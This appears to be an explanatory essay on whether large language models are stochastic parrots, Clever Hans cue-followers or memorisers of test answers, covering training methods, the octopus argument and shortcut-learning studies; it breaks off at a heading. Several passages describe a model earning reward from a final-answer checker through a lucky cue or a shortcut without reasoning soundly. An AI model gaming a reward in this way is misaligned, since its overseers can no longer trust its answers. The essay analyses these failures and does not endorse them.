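# Are large language models stochastic parrots, Clever Hans cases or memorisers of test answers?

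## Three claims about language models, and what would test them

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and continues it. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are all built around such models. They answer exam questions, write software and work through mathematics, but researchers disagree about what their correct answers show. Sceptics make three claims. The first is that the models string words together without any grasp of what the words mean. The phrase for this, "stochastic parrot", comes from a 2021 paper by Emily Bender and colleagues. The second is that they pick up irrelevant cues, as the horse Clever Hans did when he seemed to do sums. The third is that they repeat answers from their training text, a suspicion raised about the exam scores of OpenAI's GPT-4 in 2023. These claims are different, and evidence against one may not weaken the others, though people often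 combine them by calling the models "just autocomplete".

### How a language model works

Before a language model processes text, software splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The splits don't always match the parts a linguist would identify. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, give the example of "metaphysics", which GPT-4 receives as "met", "aph" and "ysics". Numbers can be split just as oddly. For the older GPT-3, 940 is one token, but 941 is two, "9" and "41".

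From the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. After "The cat is on the", a good model puts a fairly high probability on "mat" and a tiny one on "although". To write, the program draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on all the tokens before it:

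$$p(x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(x_t \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1})$$

Here $x$ is the text, $x_t$ is its $t$-th token and $T$ is the number of tokens. If the tokens of a three-token text get probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9, the text gets a probability of 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.09.

The probabilities come from training, which has several stages, the first and largest being pretraining. Developers feed the model billions or trillions of examples, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), and this takes tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips weeks or months. The model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, start out random. At each position in the text, the model predicts the next token, and the training software adjusts the parameters slightly so that the token that actually comes next gets a higher probability. *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption* (2026)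 expresses the aim as finding the parameters that maximise the sum of $\log p(x_t \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1})$ over the whole training text. This sum doesn't measure truth or how the model arrives at its probabilities.

Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text, and that is not quite the same as answering. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) shows the difference with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 gives George W. Bush, then goes on to mention the governor of Florida, an executive order and a note about the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3, a model with further training, gives Bush and his dates in office, then stops.

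The first part of that further training is instruction tuning, which continues next-token training on examples of requests followed by good responses. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI started with responses that human labellers wrote. People then ranked several of the model's outputs, and reinforcement learning (training by reward) pushed the model towards the kind they ranked higher. Lambert explains that instruction tuning adjusts the model token by token, while the training on rankings works on whole responses.

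Reasoning models come from one more round of reinforcement learning, this time on problems whose answers a program can check. The Chinese developer DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, described the method in detail. For each question the model writes 16 attempts. A checker rewards an attempt for a correct final answer and for keeping to a set format, and training then compares each attempt with its group:

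$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_{16})}$$

where $r_i$ is the reward of attempt $i$. Suppose all 16 keep to the format and 4 are correct. Each correct attempt then gets about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58, so the training makes the tokens of the correct attempts more probable and those of the wrong ones less so. In the first version, which had no worked examples to imitate at this stage, the model came to write longer and longer text before its answer, with checks and second tries in it. This intermediate text is the chain of thought. The reward places no constraint on it, though, and that matters for everything below: an attempt that reaches the right number by a lucky cue earns exactly as much as one that reaches it by sound steps.

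### "It only predicts the next word"

Language models are next-token predictors in the sense that they produce every answer as a series of next-token probabilities. The computer scientist Murray Shanahan calls this an engineering fact; Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024) quote him in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* in order to disagree with him. The dispute is about how the model computes those probabilities, which the description leaves open. Given the text "17 × 24 =", one program might put a high probability on "408" because it finds the answer in a huge stored table of products. Another might do so because it has carried out the multiplication. Both are next-token predictors, and they predict equally well on this question.

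The product formula above is the chain rule of probability, which holds for every distribution over sequences. As Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) point out in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, it follows that every process that produces text has a next-token predictor that matches it exactly. Being a next-token predictor therefore doesn't rule out any ability. Millière and Buckner call the inference that it does the "Redescription Fallacy". It is like concluding that a piano cannot produce harmony because it is a set of hammers striking strings.

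This defence shows only that a suitable predictor exists. Training may not find it, and Bachmann and Nagarajan describe how it could fail. During training, the model is given the true answer up to the token it must predict. For example, a task might be to look at a map with several roads leading out from a centre and write down, step by step, the road that ends at a given town. Only the first step takes any planning. Once the training text gives that step, each later step follows from the one before, so the model can fit nearly all of the answer without learning to choose the road. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the "Clever Hans cheat". Knowing that a model predicts the next word therefore doesn't settle what it can or can't do, and one has to look at how particular models behave.

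### How the three claims come apart

Calling a model "just a next-token predictor" is different from calling it a "stochastic parrot", and neither claim obviously entails the other. A next-word predictor could in principle be sensitive to meaning, as Grzankowski and colleagues note, and real parrots mimic sounds without predicting words. Likewise, none of the three sceptical claims obviously entails another.

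The parrot claim concerns meaning. It could hold even if the other two were false, and a pocket calculator shows how. It correctly adds two numbers that nobody has ever added before, so it has no stored sum to fall back on, and it uses no irrelevant cue. Yet few people would credit it with a grasp of what a number is. Perhaps a language model is a calculator for text in this sense, with sound methods and no meaning. (Whether that is a coherent thing to say about a system that handles language depends on what one takes meaning to be.)

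The Clever Hans claim is about which features of the question the answer depends on. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes an image classifier that detected pneumonia well on X-rays from the hospitals it had trained on but surprisingly badly on X-rays from elsewhere. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, which helped it predict pneumonia because the disease is more common among some hospitals' patients than others'. It could do this with scans it had never processed, so it wasn't recalling stored answers. Understanding a question doesn't rule out using a shortcut either, since a student who follows every word of a multiple-choice paper can still tick the longest option because it is usually right.

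The last claim, memorisation, is about where the answer came from. A student who finds the answer key online and learns it by heart needs no cue and may understand the questions, but she hasn't worked out the answers herself. The extreme case is a machine that the philosopher Ned Block imagined in 1981, now commonly called "Blockhead", which stores a prepared reply to anything an examiner could ask.

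Geirhos and colleagues count rote learning as a kind of shortcut, which is reasonable for their purposes, but detecting memorised answers takes a different test from detecting reliance on a cue. Removing a cue won't lower the score of a model that has memorised the answers, and a model that relies on a cue can still do well on newly written questions if they contain the same cue.

### Four routes to one answer

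Consider a problem of the sort that fills school workbooks:

> A baker packs 6 rolls into each bag. She fills 7 bags and has 5 rolls left over. How many rolls did she bake? Options: 18, 42, 47, 210.

The answer is 47, and a model could get there in at least four ways.

The model could use **recall**. In that case, the problem and its answer appeared together on a worksheet site, and the model stored the pair during training. It now outputs "47" because "47" followed these words before, without doing any arithmetic.

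The model could use a **shortcut**. The test-writer built the wrong options from likely mistakes: 18 is the sum of the three numbers, 42 leaves out the spare rolls, and 210 is the product of all three. If the writer does this throughout the test, the right answer may tend to be the second-largest option. A model that always picks the second-largest option would then score well without using the text of the questions.

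The model could use **template matching**. "Equal groups with some left over" is a stock type of question, and very common in the training text. The model recognises the type and fills in the stored solution, group size times number of groups plus remainder. The answer does depend on the numbers, and the model does the arithmetic, but it doesn't check that the story fits the type. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Reasoning*, ask the reader to imagine one model that has seen three questions of some kind and another that has seen ten thousand. The first may have to work out the next question, while the second can answer from something like muscle memory.

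Or it could use a **general procedure**, in which it works out what each sentence implies about the number of rolls, carries the result forward, and stops when it has the answer. The same steps would also work on a type of story that was not in the training text.

Here, "reasoning" means only this fourth route, a sequence of steps that also works on cases unlike those seen in training. This definition doesn't require consciousness, understanding or any likeness to human thought, and the calculator meets it for addition. Some researchers require more. Nwadike and colleagues define reasoning as a kind of search in which both the choice of the next step and the decision to stop depend on the intermediate results, so a fixed recipe doesn't qualify however widely it works. They also want evaluators to judge the written steps as well as the answer. The advantage of the less demanding definition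 is that evaluators can test for it from outside, by changing the problem. But the word "unlike" is imprecise, because any new problem resembles some old one in some respect. Generality is therefore a matter of degree, and a procedure is more general if it still works after bigger changes to the problem.

A model can recall some answers and work out others, just as most adults recall that 6 × 7 is 42 but work out 6,318 × 794 on paper. It can also do both within a single answer. If a model recalls 6 × 7 in the middle of a general procedure, it would be strange to call the whole answer memorised. *The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning* (Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari, 2026) treats the two as ends of a spectrum. In this account, the position on the spectrum depends on how much of the earlier text the next token depends on. If a model's working restates the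 position after each operation ("current equation is 2*x = 20"), the next step needs only that last line, and the model can join short familiar steps into long chains that are new. If the working never restates it, the model has to match a long stretch of context all at once. "Does it reason or does it memorise?" is therefore a badly formed question about a model as a whole, and is better asked about a given model on a given kind of problem.

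### What each route predicts

A single right answer does not give away its route. The way to find out is to change the problem so that the routes lead to different answers. These are the predictions for a model that uses one route only:

| Route | The problem is new | Its numbers change | Its rule changes | It gets longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | Wrong, apart from lucky guesses | Wrong, often with the old answer | Wrong, often with the old answer | Wrong |
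| Shortcut | Right while the cue still points to the answer | The same | The same | The same |
| Template matching | Right if the type is familiar | Right | Wrong, with the answer the old rule would give | Right up to the length the template covers, then a sharp drop |
| General procedure | Right | Right | Right | Mostly right, with a gradual decline as slips add up |

The baker problem, asked without the answer options, can be changed in two ways to help show how a model reaches its answer. If the numbers become 8 rolls a bag, 9 bags and 3 left over, the correct answer is 75. Recall would produce 47 or something arbitrary, while template matching and a general procedure would both produce 75, so this change exposes recall but doesn't distinguish the other two. The second change keeps the old numbers but alters the rule: the baker uses 7 bags, but the last one holds only 5 rolls. That makes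 six full bags of 6 rolls plus 5 more, or 41. A general procedure gives 41, while template matching still gives 47, and recall quite possibly does too. If a model answers 47, the first change is needed to tell which of those two it used.

A test separates two routes to an answer only if they predict different results. A high score on an ordinary benchmark (a fixed set of questions with known answers) often can't separate them, because either route could produce it. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of a small network that sorts pictures into stars and moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, the moons are in the other two corners, and the stars are bigger. A rule about shape, a rule about position and a rule that counts white pixels would all sort these pictures correctly, and testing the network on more pictures of the same kind wouldn't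 show which rule it uses. A picture of a star in a moon's corner would separate the shape rule from the position rule, because they would give different answers.

The shortcut row is the one in the table that is difficult to test, because all four changes can leave the cue in place. To catch the model that picks the second-largest option, a tester has to rewrite the options so that the right answer is the largest, or remove them. The tester also has to think of the cue first. A tester can therefore rule out particular shortcuts, but it is hard to see how anyone could rule out all of them.

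The last column also needs care, because a model that follows a general procedure can still make mistakes. If each step succeeds with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and errors are not corrected, a chain of $n$ steps is correct with probability $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. In Bachmann and Nagarajan's example, an error rate of 1% per token gives a chance above 86% of at least one error within 200 tokens. A model that checks its work and backtracks may do better. Falling accuracy on longer problems is therefore weak evidence against a procedure, and the way accuracy falls with length is more informative than the fact that it falls. Models that must answer at once are also limited because one pass through the network allows only a fixed depth of computation, as Nwadike and colleagues stress. A chain of thought gets round this limit by letting the model write down partial results and build on them. Without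 it, a model may fail on a long problem for reasons that have little to do with which route it would otherwise take.

Two existing designs show how researchers make the predictions differ. SCAN, a set of artificial commands that Millière and Buckner describe, pairs phrases such as "jump twice" with sequences of actions. Its makers control the training examples, so they can train a network on short commands and test it on longer ones that they know are new to it. Outsiders can't control the training text of a commercial model, so *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026) instead uses positions that range from very common, which a model could handle from memory, to completely novel. Because the rules of chess are the same in every position, a model that applies them should make legal moves throughout, while one that relies on stored games should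 get worse as the positions become less common.

The table has no row for the parrot claim because its rows describe how a model reaches its answers, while the claim is about whether the model means anything by them. A system could give the right answer in every column and still mean nothing by it. Test scores can count against the claim only if its defenders add a premise, for example that a system without meaning must fail on cases its training text did not cover. Successes like those in the bottom row would then be evidence against their view.

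## The parrot claim: word patterns without meaning

The phrase "stochastic parrot" comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), a paper by the linguist Emily Bender with Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who signed it "Shmargaret Shmitchell". "Stochastic" means random in a way that probabilities describe. Most of the paper is about other things, mainly the cost of training ever larger models, the biases in text taken from the web, and the difficulty of documenting so much text.

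Bender and colleagues describe a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, according to how likely the forms are to combine, "but without any reference to meaning". They add that the resulting text is not based on an intention to communicate, a model of the world or a model of the reader's state of mind. They call such text "seemingly coherent" because they think readers supply the coherence, as people make sense of any text by imagining who wrote it and what that person wanted to say. In one of their examples, two other researchers gave GPT-3 a question about a Russian mercenary group, and the model continued with more questions and answers, including a detailed military career for the group's leader.

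Bender still holds this view. In the El País interview *Emily Bender y Alex Hanna* (2026), she said that language models only manipulate form. In El Español's *Emily Bender, experta en IA* (2026), she said that readers imagine a mind behind the text where there is none. The reasoning behind both statements is in a paper published the year before the parrot paper.

### Why text might not be enough

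That paper grew out of a long argument on Twitter in 2018, which *To Dissect an Octopus* recounts, over whether a system could learn the meaning of language from text alone. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argued that it could not ("NLU" stands for natural language understanding). Their argument has three premises:

1. Meaning is a relation between language and something outside language.
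2. During training, a language model receives only the form of language.
3. Form alone doesn't contain enough information to work out the relation.

If all three are true, a language model can't learn meaning. "Form" here covers whatever one can observe of language, such as marks on a page, bytes or sounds. Bender and Koller write the meaning relation as

$$M \subseteq E \times I$$

where $E$ is the set of expressions and $I$ the set of communicative intents, the things people want to get across. A pair $(e, i)$ belongs to $M$ if people can use the expression $e$ to convey the intent $i$, and to understand $e$ is to get from $e$ to $i$. "Open the window!" goes with a wish about a window, and a window is not a piece of language.

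A dictionary gives the conventional meaning of an expression, which stays the same on every occasion, but the listener has to use the situation to guess what the speaker intends. When a photographer asks someone to "do a Napoleon for the camera", the listener must work out that the photographer wants them to put a hand inside their coat. Bender and Koller claim that a model trained on form can learn neither conventional meanings nor speakers' intents.

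The first premise is a definition, and the second was a fact about how developers trained the leading language models of the time, so only the third needs support. A thought experiment shows why it is plausible. In a mirror image of our world, people would call "left" the side that we would call right, but they would have written exactly the same books. A reader with no body and no camera could learn from those books that left and right are opposites and that most people write with the right hand, but could never learn which side is which.

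Bender and Koller make their case about language in general with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, live on separate islands and send each other messages through an undersea telegraph cable. An octopus, O, taps the cable. It has never observed the islands and knows no English at first, but it is extremely good at statistics, and over time it learns to predict how B will respond to A. Then it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

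O can handle small talk from A because its replies only need to be coherent. A then sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks what B thinks of it. O doesn't know what a coconut or a rope is, but the message resembles earlier ones about mangos and nails, to which B often replied "Cool idea, great job!", so O sends the same reply. A may well accept this, though only because she reads a meaning into it. Later, a bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and asks how to make a weapon out of them. O fails here because a useful answer depends on what sticks and bears are actually like, and O can't connect the words to the things. A would notice the failure, but the bear eats her first. When Bender and Koller sent a similar cry for help to GPT-2, it replied, "You're not going to get away with this!"

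The story is meant to establish two separate conclusions, that O never learned what the words mean and that someone will eventually discover this. The first could be true even if O gave excellent advice about bears. The second is a prediction about behaviour, which Bender and Koller make when they write that a system trained only on form would fail "a sufficiently sensitive test".

That prediction hasn't held up, at least in the bear example, since a current chatbot will give sensible suggestions about the sticks. This alone is weak evidence, because the web is full of advice about bears and discussions of this story. However, Bender and Koller can't attribute the chatbot's success to the amount of text it was trained on, since they let the octopus listen for as long as it likes. They think this wouldn't help because people always have new things to say, so O would have to memorise infinitely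 many pairs of messages and replies. But that follows only if O looks up whole messages, as Block's machine does. If O has learned how the parts of messages combine, it could use a finite store to produce suitable replies to messages that nobody has sent before.

### Replies to the argument

Some philosophers and scientists reject the definition of meaning behind the parrot claim. In *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022), Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argue that a large part of meaning lies in conceptual role, the way a concept connects to other concepts. This fits a word like "unless", which has no object to point at. Someone who draws the right conclusions from sentences containing "unless" surely understands it. "Unicorn" also has a meaning, even though there are no unicorns. A language model could in principle have concepts with the right connections. Whether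 it does depends on how its internal states relate to one another, so Piantadosi and Hill think nobody can determine the answer from the training data or the training objective.

Conceptual role accounts less well for "left", because the books in the mirror world give the word exactly the role it has in ours, yet it refers to the other side. The philosopher Diego Marconi distinguished inferential competence, which is knowing how a word connects to other words, from referential competence, which is being able to apply it to things. Someone who has read about truffles for years but couldn't pick one out on a market stall has a lot of inferential competence with the word but little referential competence. A model trained only on text might be in the same position with nearly every word for a physical thing. Bender and Koller would call what it has a reflection of meaning, not meaning itself.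 I suspect most readers will feel that the disagreement is partly about which of the two competences should be called meaning.

Another reply accepts that words need a link to the world but holds that a model can inherit this link from its training text. The philosopher Hilary Putnam admitted that he couldn't tell an elm from a beech. His word "elm" still referred to elms, because he belonged to a community whose use of the word leads back to the trees. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen apply this idea to language models in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2024). They argue that because the strings in the training text have a history that leads back to things, a model's words may refer to those things too.

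Saul Kripke's account of how names pass from speaker to speaker, however, requires each new speaker to intend to use the name for whatever the previous speaker used it for, and Bender disputes that models intend anything. Reference of this kind also requires little understanding. Putnam's "elm" referred to elms although he knew almost nothing about them, so a model's "elm" could too.

Startwords' *mapping latent spaces* objects that historians often treat meaning as collective. A dispute about what a novel means may depend more on books from a century earlier than on what the author intended. If so, generated text could have meaning without any intent behind it. This seems right about texts, but it leaves open whether the model understands them.

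The third premise can be challenged more directly, because people write about the world and so the patterns in their text carry information about it. Someone with only a table of distances between unnamed towns can reconstruct a map of them, though the table doesn't show which way is north or whether the map is a mirror image. Text may contain enough relations of this sort to determine much of what it describes, leaving a few gaps, such as the meaning of "left", that a handful of outside facts would fill.

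Bender and Koller's second thought experiment is a fair test of this. They imagine training a model on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, with no compiler and no sample inputs or outputs, then asking it for a program's output. They think this is impossible because the code doesn't include information on how to execute it. Colleagues objected that real code on GitHub includes unit tests, which state what a function should return for a given input. Bender and Koller accept that a model could conceivably learn meaning from these tests, but only if its developer has equipped it to identify and interpret them. That condition looks too strong, because language models can now often predict a short program's output, and next-token training doesn't specially equip them to recognise unit tests. Ordinary text also has counterparts to unit tests, such as exercises with solutions, which suggests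 that pure form is rarer in real training data than Bender and Koller assume.

Bender and Koller also name a result that would seem to contradict their conclusion. Some translation systems learn from separate texts in two languages, with no translated sentences to show which words correspond. If these systems became as accurate as those trained on translations, it would seem that meaning could be learned from form. But Bender and Koller suggest that accurate translation may not require understanding. Anyone who responds this way to every such result can keep the conclusion whatever the models do, but it then no longer predicts anything about them.

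The argument doesn't cover most chatbots of 2026. Bender and Koller use "language model" to mean a system trained only to predict strings, and they grant that a system could learn some meaning if its training data ties text to something else, such as photographs. Developers now also train many models on images and on human rankings and automatic checks of their answers. In a May post, *Stochastic Parrots: Frequently Unasked Questions*, Bender (2026) allows that models trained on both images and text may have a thin kind of understanding.

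A captioned photograph can show which side is left, but seeing pictures with words may not be enough to learn a language. Bender and Koller also cite a report that Dutch children who chose to watch German television didn't learn German from it. They conclude that children need interaction, above all moments when child and adult attend to the same thing and both know it. If that is also true of machines, feedback from people might help more than pictures. Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière defend a version of this idea in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), arguing that training on human feedback can give a model's internal states the right kind of connection to the world, and that images are neither necessary nor sufficient for it. The connection is loose, however, because people reward answers that they believe or like, and these are not always true.

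Feedback also complicates the 2021 description. The writer and artist Eryk Salvaggio (2026), who is sympathetic to the paper, went through its definition line by line. He found the denial of any "model of the reader's state of mind" the hardest part to accept, because an industry now calibrates the text to an imagined reader. He still thinks the intent is missing.

### What is left to test

In her May post, Bender also corrects two readings of the phrase. She says that it is a description of language models, not an empirical hypothesis about them, and that it does not mean they repeat their training text word for word. The second reading is common. El País explains the phrase as meaning that models repeat their training data probabilistically, and Bender's *Media* page lists a 2024 interview in *Le Monde* headlined "Chatbots are like parrots, they repeat without understanding". The same page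 lists an interview by Gwendolyn Rak in *IEEE Spectrum*, dated 30 June 2026 and titled "Emily Bender Sets the Record Straight on 'Stochastic Parrots'".

Margaret Mitchell published her own defence, *No, "AI" is not a Stochastic Parrot* (2026), two months before Bender's. She writes that the phrase was designed to name the logical error of concluding that language models are intelligent because they produce fluent language, which people associate with intelligence. She is right that this doesn't follow. But that doesn't show that the models aren't intelligent, and the stronger arguments in 2026 that they are intelligent are based on problems they have solved, which fluency alone wouldn't explain.

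Some experiments can't test a description of how a system is built, but others can. No lap time could show that an electric car has a petrol engine, but opening the bonnet could. Similarly, test scores may be irrelevant to what goes on inside a language model, while an inspection of its internals is not. Bender and Inie (2026) take the first half of this position in *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'*, where they write that even flawless execution of a task associated with intelligence doesn't make a system intelligent. And if the description of a model only amounts to "it combines forms according to probabilities", concluding from it that the model lacks some ability would be the Redescription Fallacy again.

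The 2021 description contains more than that, and so do the versions in circulation. They differ a great deal in what they predict:

| Version of the claim | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The system has no intention to communicate | Nothing about test scores | No test score |
| Nothing can learn meaning from text alone | A model trained only on text fails a sensitive enough test | Such a model passing harder and harder tests |
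| The text rests on no model of the world | Nothing inside the system tracks the situation that the text describes | Internal patterns that track it and affect the output |
| The system repeats its training text | Long passages of output match the training text | Long passages with no match |
| Correct answers are luck | Scores no better than guessing | Scores far above guessing |
| The system cannot reason | Failure on problems unlike those in training | Success on such problems |

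The version about intention best fits Bender's remark about hypotheses. In a footnote, the 2021 paper suggests recognising communicative intent by asking whether the system, or the organisation that deploys it, is accountable for the truth of the system's output. Salvaggio's short definition likewise refers to fluent text from systems that "operate without accountability". The lack of accountability is a serious concern, but it isn't a fact about how the model works. A company could accept legal responsibility for its chatbot's statements without changing any of the model's parameters.

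Bender and colleagues base their denial of a model of the world on the training data, which they say never included sharing thoughts with a listener. That inference is shaky, because a system can develop internal structure that no one put into its training data. Researchers have reported a representation of the board inside a small network trained only on lists of moves in the game Othello. Salvaggio reads the sentence more narrowly, as a claim about what the text is grounded in and not about what the model contains. On his reading, the Othello result may not count against it, but it is much less clear what the sentence rules out.

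Bender herself has put forward the version about luck. As The Student Life's *Emily Bender on AI as a 'stochastic parrot'* reports, she told an audience at Harvey Mudd College in November 2024 that when a model's output is correct, "that is just by chance", and compared it to a Magic 8 Ball, a toy that gives stock answers at random. Taken literally, this is easy to check. Someone who guesses at 100 questions with four options each will get 25 right on average, with a standard deviation of

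$$\sqrt{100 \times 0.25 \times 0.75} \approx 4.3$$

A score of 90 would be 15 standard deviations above that. Language models regularly score far above guessing on tests of this kind, so the claim is false if taken literally. Bender may have meant that the models don't aim at the truth, so nothing guarantees a correct answer. That could well be true, but a barometer doesn't aim at the truth either, and its readings aren't correct by luck.

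A model can score above guessing by recall or by a shortcut, so such scores don't establish understanding. The 2021 paper relies on this point when it states that "no actual language understanding is taking place" when language models do well on tests of understanding, and that researchers can show this by removing spurious cues from the test data. That is an empirical claim, whatever Bender now says about the phrase "stochastic parrot", and the evidence for it fits the Clever Hans comparison better than the parrot one.

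## Clever Hans: right answers taken from cues

Animal psychologists have long tested suspected cues by removing them to see whether the right answers stop. The most famous use of this technique was on Hans, a Berlin horse that in 1904 seemed able to do sums, read, spell and recognise musical notes, answering by tapping a hoof. His owner, Wilhelm von Osten, a former secondary-school mathematics teacher, had spent four years teaching him with a counting frame and rewarding him with carrots and bread.

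Many people suspected a trick. In September 1904 a commission of thirteen men, including a circus manager, a zoo director and the psychologist Carl Stumpf, watched the horse perform over two days and said they had found no trickery. The commission had examined only whether the questioners were cheating, and it recommended further investigation, but many readers took its statement to mean that Hans could think.

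Von Osten believed in his horse, and the people who cued Hans didn't know they were doing it, so the case wasn't a fraud. Von Osten let strangers question Hans while he was away. When Hans first failed with blinkers on, von Osten was so surprised and so angry with the horse that the investigators expected him to give up his theory, but a day later he believed in it as firmly as ever.

### How Pfungst tested the horse

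Stumpf and his colleague Oskar Pfungst worked with Hans in October and November 1904. Pfungst's *Clever Hans* (1907, English edition 1911) compares the horse's answers when the questioner knew the solution with his answers when nobody present knew it. To test reading, someone held up a number card that only Hans could see. To test addition, von Osten whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so only Hans could know the total. They then repeated each problem with the answer known.

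| Test | Cue available | Cue missing |
|---|---|---|
| Reading number cards | 98% right (42 tests) | 8% right (49 tests) |
| Finding a written word in a row | 100% (14) | 0% (12) |
| Adding two whispered numbers | 29 of 31 | 3 of 31 |
| Answering in large blinkers | 89% with the questioner in view (56) | 6% with the questioner out of view (35) |

Pfungst put the few right answers in the last column down to chance.

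The blinkers had to be large, about 15 centimetres square. With the smaller ones that von Osten first allowed, Hans was right in 24% of the tests in which he apparently couldn't see the questioner, and in 72% of those in which nobody could be sure whether he could. Some earlier observers had concluded that Hans needed no visual sign, but they had relied on coverings of this sort, which removed only part of the cue.

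The cue was a movement of the head. After asking a question, people bent forward slightly to watch the hoof, and Hans began to tap. When he reached the right number, they relaxed, their heads jerked up a little, and he stopped. Pfungst checked this by making the movements on purpose. He asked Hans to add 3 and 4 but stayed bent until the fourteenth tap, and Hans tapped 14. Hans also began to tap if Pfungst bent down to write a note without asking anything. The horse responded accurately to the usual signal from up to three and a half metres away. Between four and four and a half metres, only a third of his answers were right, and beyond that none were.

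Pfungst then played the part of the horse in the laboratory. He tapped while people concentrated on a number, and nearly all of them gave the same sort of jerk, usually less than a millimetre. When people thought of words such as "up" or "left", he guessed correctly in 73% of 350 trials. They didn't know how he did it, and those he asked to explain it guessed wrongly.

Von Osten rewarded Hans for the right number of taps because he had no way to reward the arithmetic. The horse could earn as many carrots by stopping when the questioner's head jerked as by counting. Similarly, when the reward in training a reasoning model depends only on the final answer, the model can earn it without reasoning correctly.

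### How a network learns a cue

A network can learn a shortcut from ordinary labelled examples, and a small invented dataset shows how. Suppose researchers want a network to decide whether one sentence contradicts another. They pay people to write 200 pairs, half of them contradictions. The quickest way to contradict a sentence is to put "not" in it, so the word appears in the second sentence of 80 of the contradictions, but in only 10 of the other pairs. Here are four of them:

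| First sentence | Second sentence | Contradiction? |
|---|---|---|
| The museum opens on Mondays. | The museum does not open on Mondays. | Yes |
| Ana owns a car. | Ana does not own a car. | Yes |
| The soup was hot. | The soup was cold. | Yes |
| Two men are playing chess. | Two people are playing a game. | No |

Consider a very small model that can use only one feature, whether the second sentence contains "not":

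$$p = \sigma(b + wx)$$

Here $p$ is the probability it gives to "contradiction", $x$ is 1 if "not" is present and 0 otherwise, $b$ and $w$ are adjustable numbers, and $\sigma$ is a function that turns any number into a probability. At first $b$ and $w$ are both 0, so $p$ is 0.5 for every pair. Training then pushes $w$ by an amount proportional to the total error on the pairs that contain "not", where a contradiction counts as 1 and anything else as 0:

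$$80 \times (1 - 0.5) + 10 \times (0 - 0.5) = 35$$

The total is positive, so $w$ rises, and the word starts to count as evidence of contradiction. Training settles when the probabilities match the frequencies in the data, which are 80/90 (about 0.89) with "not" and 20/110 (about 0.18) without it. If the model answers "contradiction" whenever $p$ is above 0.5, it gets 170 of the 200 pairs (85%) right without using the first sentence.

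A large network could instead learn to compare the two sentences, but this requires many parameters to change together, while the word "not" helps from the first step. Relying on the cue also leaves less error to drive the network towards a better method. A contradiction that contains "not" produces an error of 0.5 at the start and only 0.11 once the network relies on the cue. Over all 200 pairs, the total error falls from 100 to about 51, and half of the remainder comes from the 30 exceptions. If the same people write the test, the network will score about 85% there too. It would wrongly label "The museum is closed on Mondays" followed by "The museum is not open on Mondays" as a contradiction.

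Timothy Niven and Hung-Yu Kao reported a real case in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments* (2019). BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, scored up to 77% on a test of choosing the statement that connects a reason to a claim. Untrained people averaged about 80%. Pacchiardi, Cheke and colleagues recount in *Leaving the Barn Door Open for Clever Hans* (2024) that BERT was exploiting the word "not" and word pairs such as "will not". Niven and Kao added a mirrored copy of each question, with the claim negated and the right answer switched, so that every such word occurred equally often in right and wrong answers. BERT's accuracy then dropped to about the level of guessing.

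In the same year, Thomas McCoy, Ellie Pavlick and Tal Linzen's *Right for the Wrong Reasons* introduced a test set named HANS, after the horse. In a popular training set, a second sentence usually followed from the first if it reused the same words. A network could therefore learn to count shared words, so HANS includes pairs for which that method gives the wrong answer. For example, "The doctor was paid by the actor" doesn't imply "The doctor paid the actor", though it contains every word of it. BERT and several other models scored far below 50% on such pairs. Random guessing would score about 50%, so the lower scores are stronger evidence that the models relied on shared words. BERT did much better after training on examples like those in HANS, which suggests that the fault lay largely in the training data.

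Both studies used models that researchers had trained further on examples from the task. Current chatbots are usually tested on a benchmark without such training, which makes it harder for them to learn its writers' habits. Their general training could still have included similar questions, or leaked questions from the benchmark itself.

Pacchiardi and colleagues looked for such habits in 19 benchmarks that researchers use for large language models, on subjects from moral judgement to law. They trained a simple statistical classifier on the words and pairs of words in the questions, or on measures of readability. It couldn't do any legal or moral reasoning. They then measured how far its answers beat chance with Cohen's kappa:

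$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

where $P_o$ is the share of right answers and $P_e$ the share that guessing would produce. With two equally likely options, 80% right gives a kappa of (0.8 − 0.5)/0.5 = 0.6. The classifier reached more than 0.2 on nine of the benchmarks, and more than 0.6 on a few, including one about whether a bill would matter to a company.

This shows that the cues exist, but not that language models use them. Pacchiardi and colleagues investigated this by comparing how 44 models did on the questions the classifier got right and on those it got wrong. Models from OpenAI, Meta and two other developers did slightly better on the first group. The researchers call this inconclusive, since those questions may just be easier.

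### Answers without the question or the image

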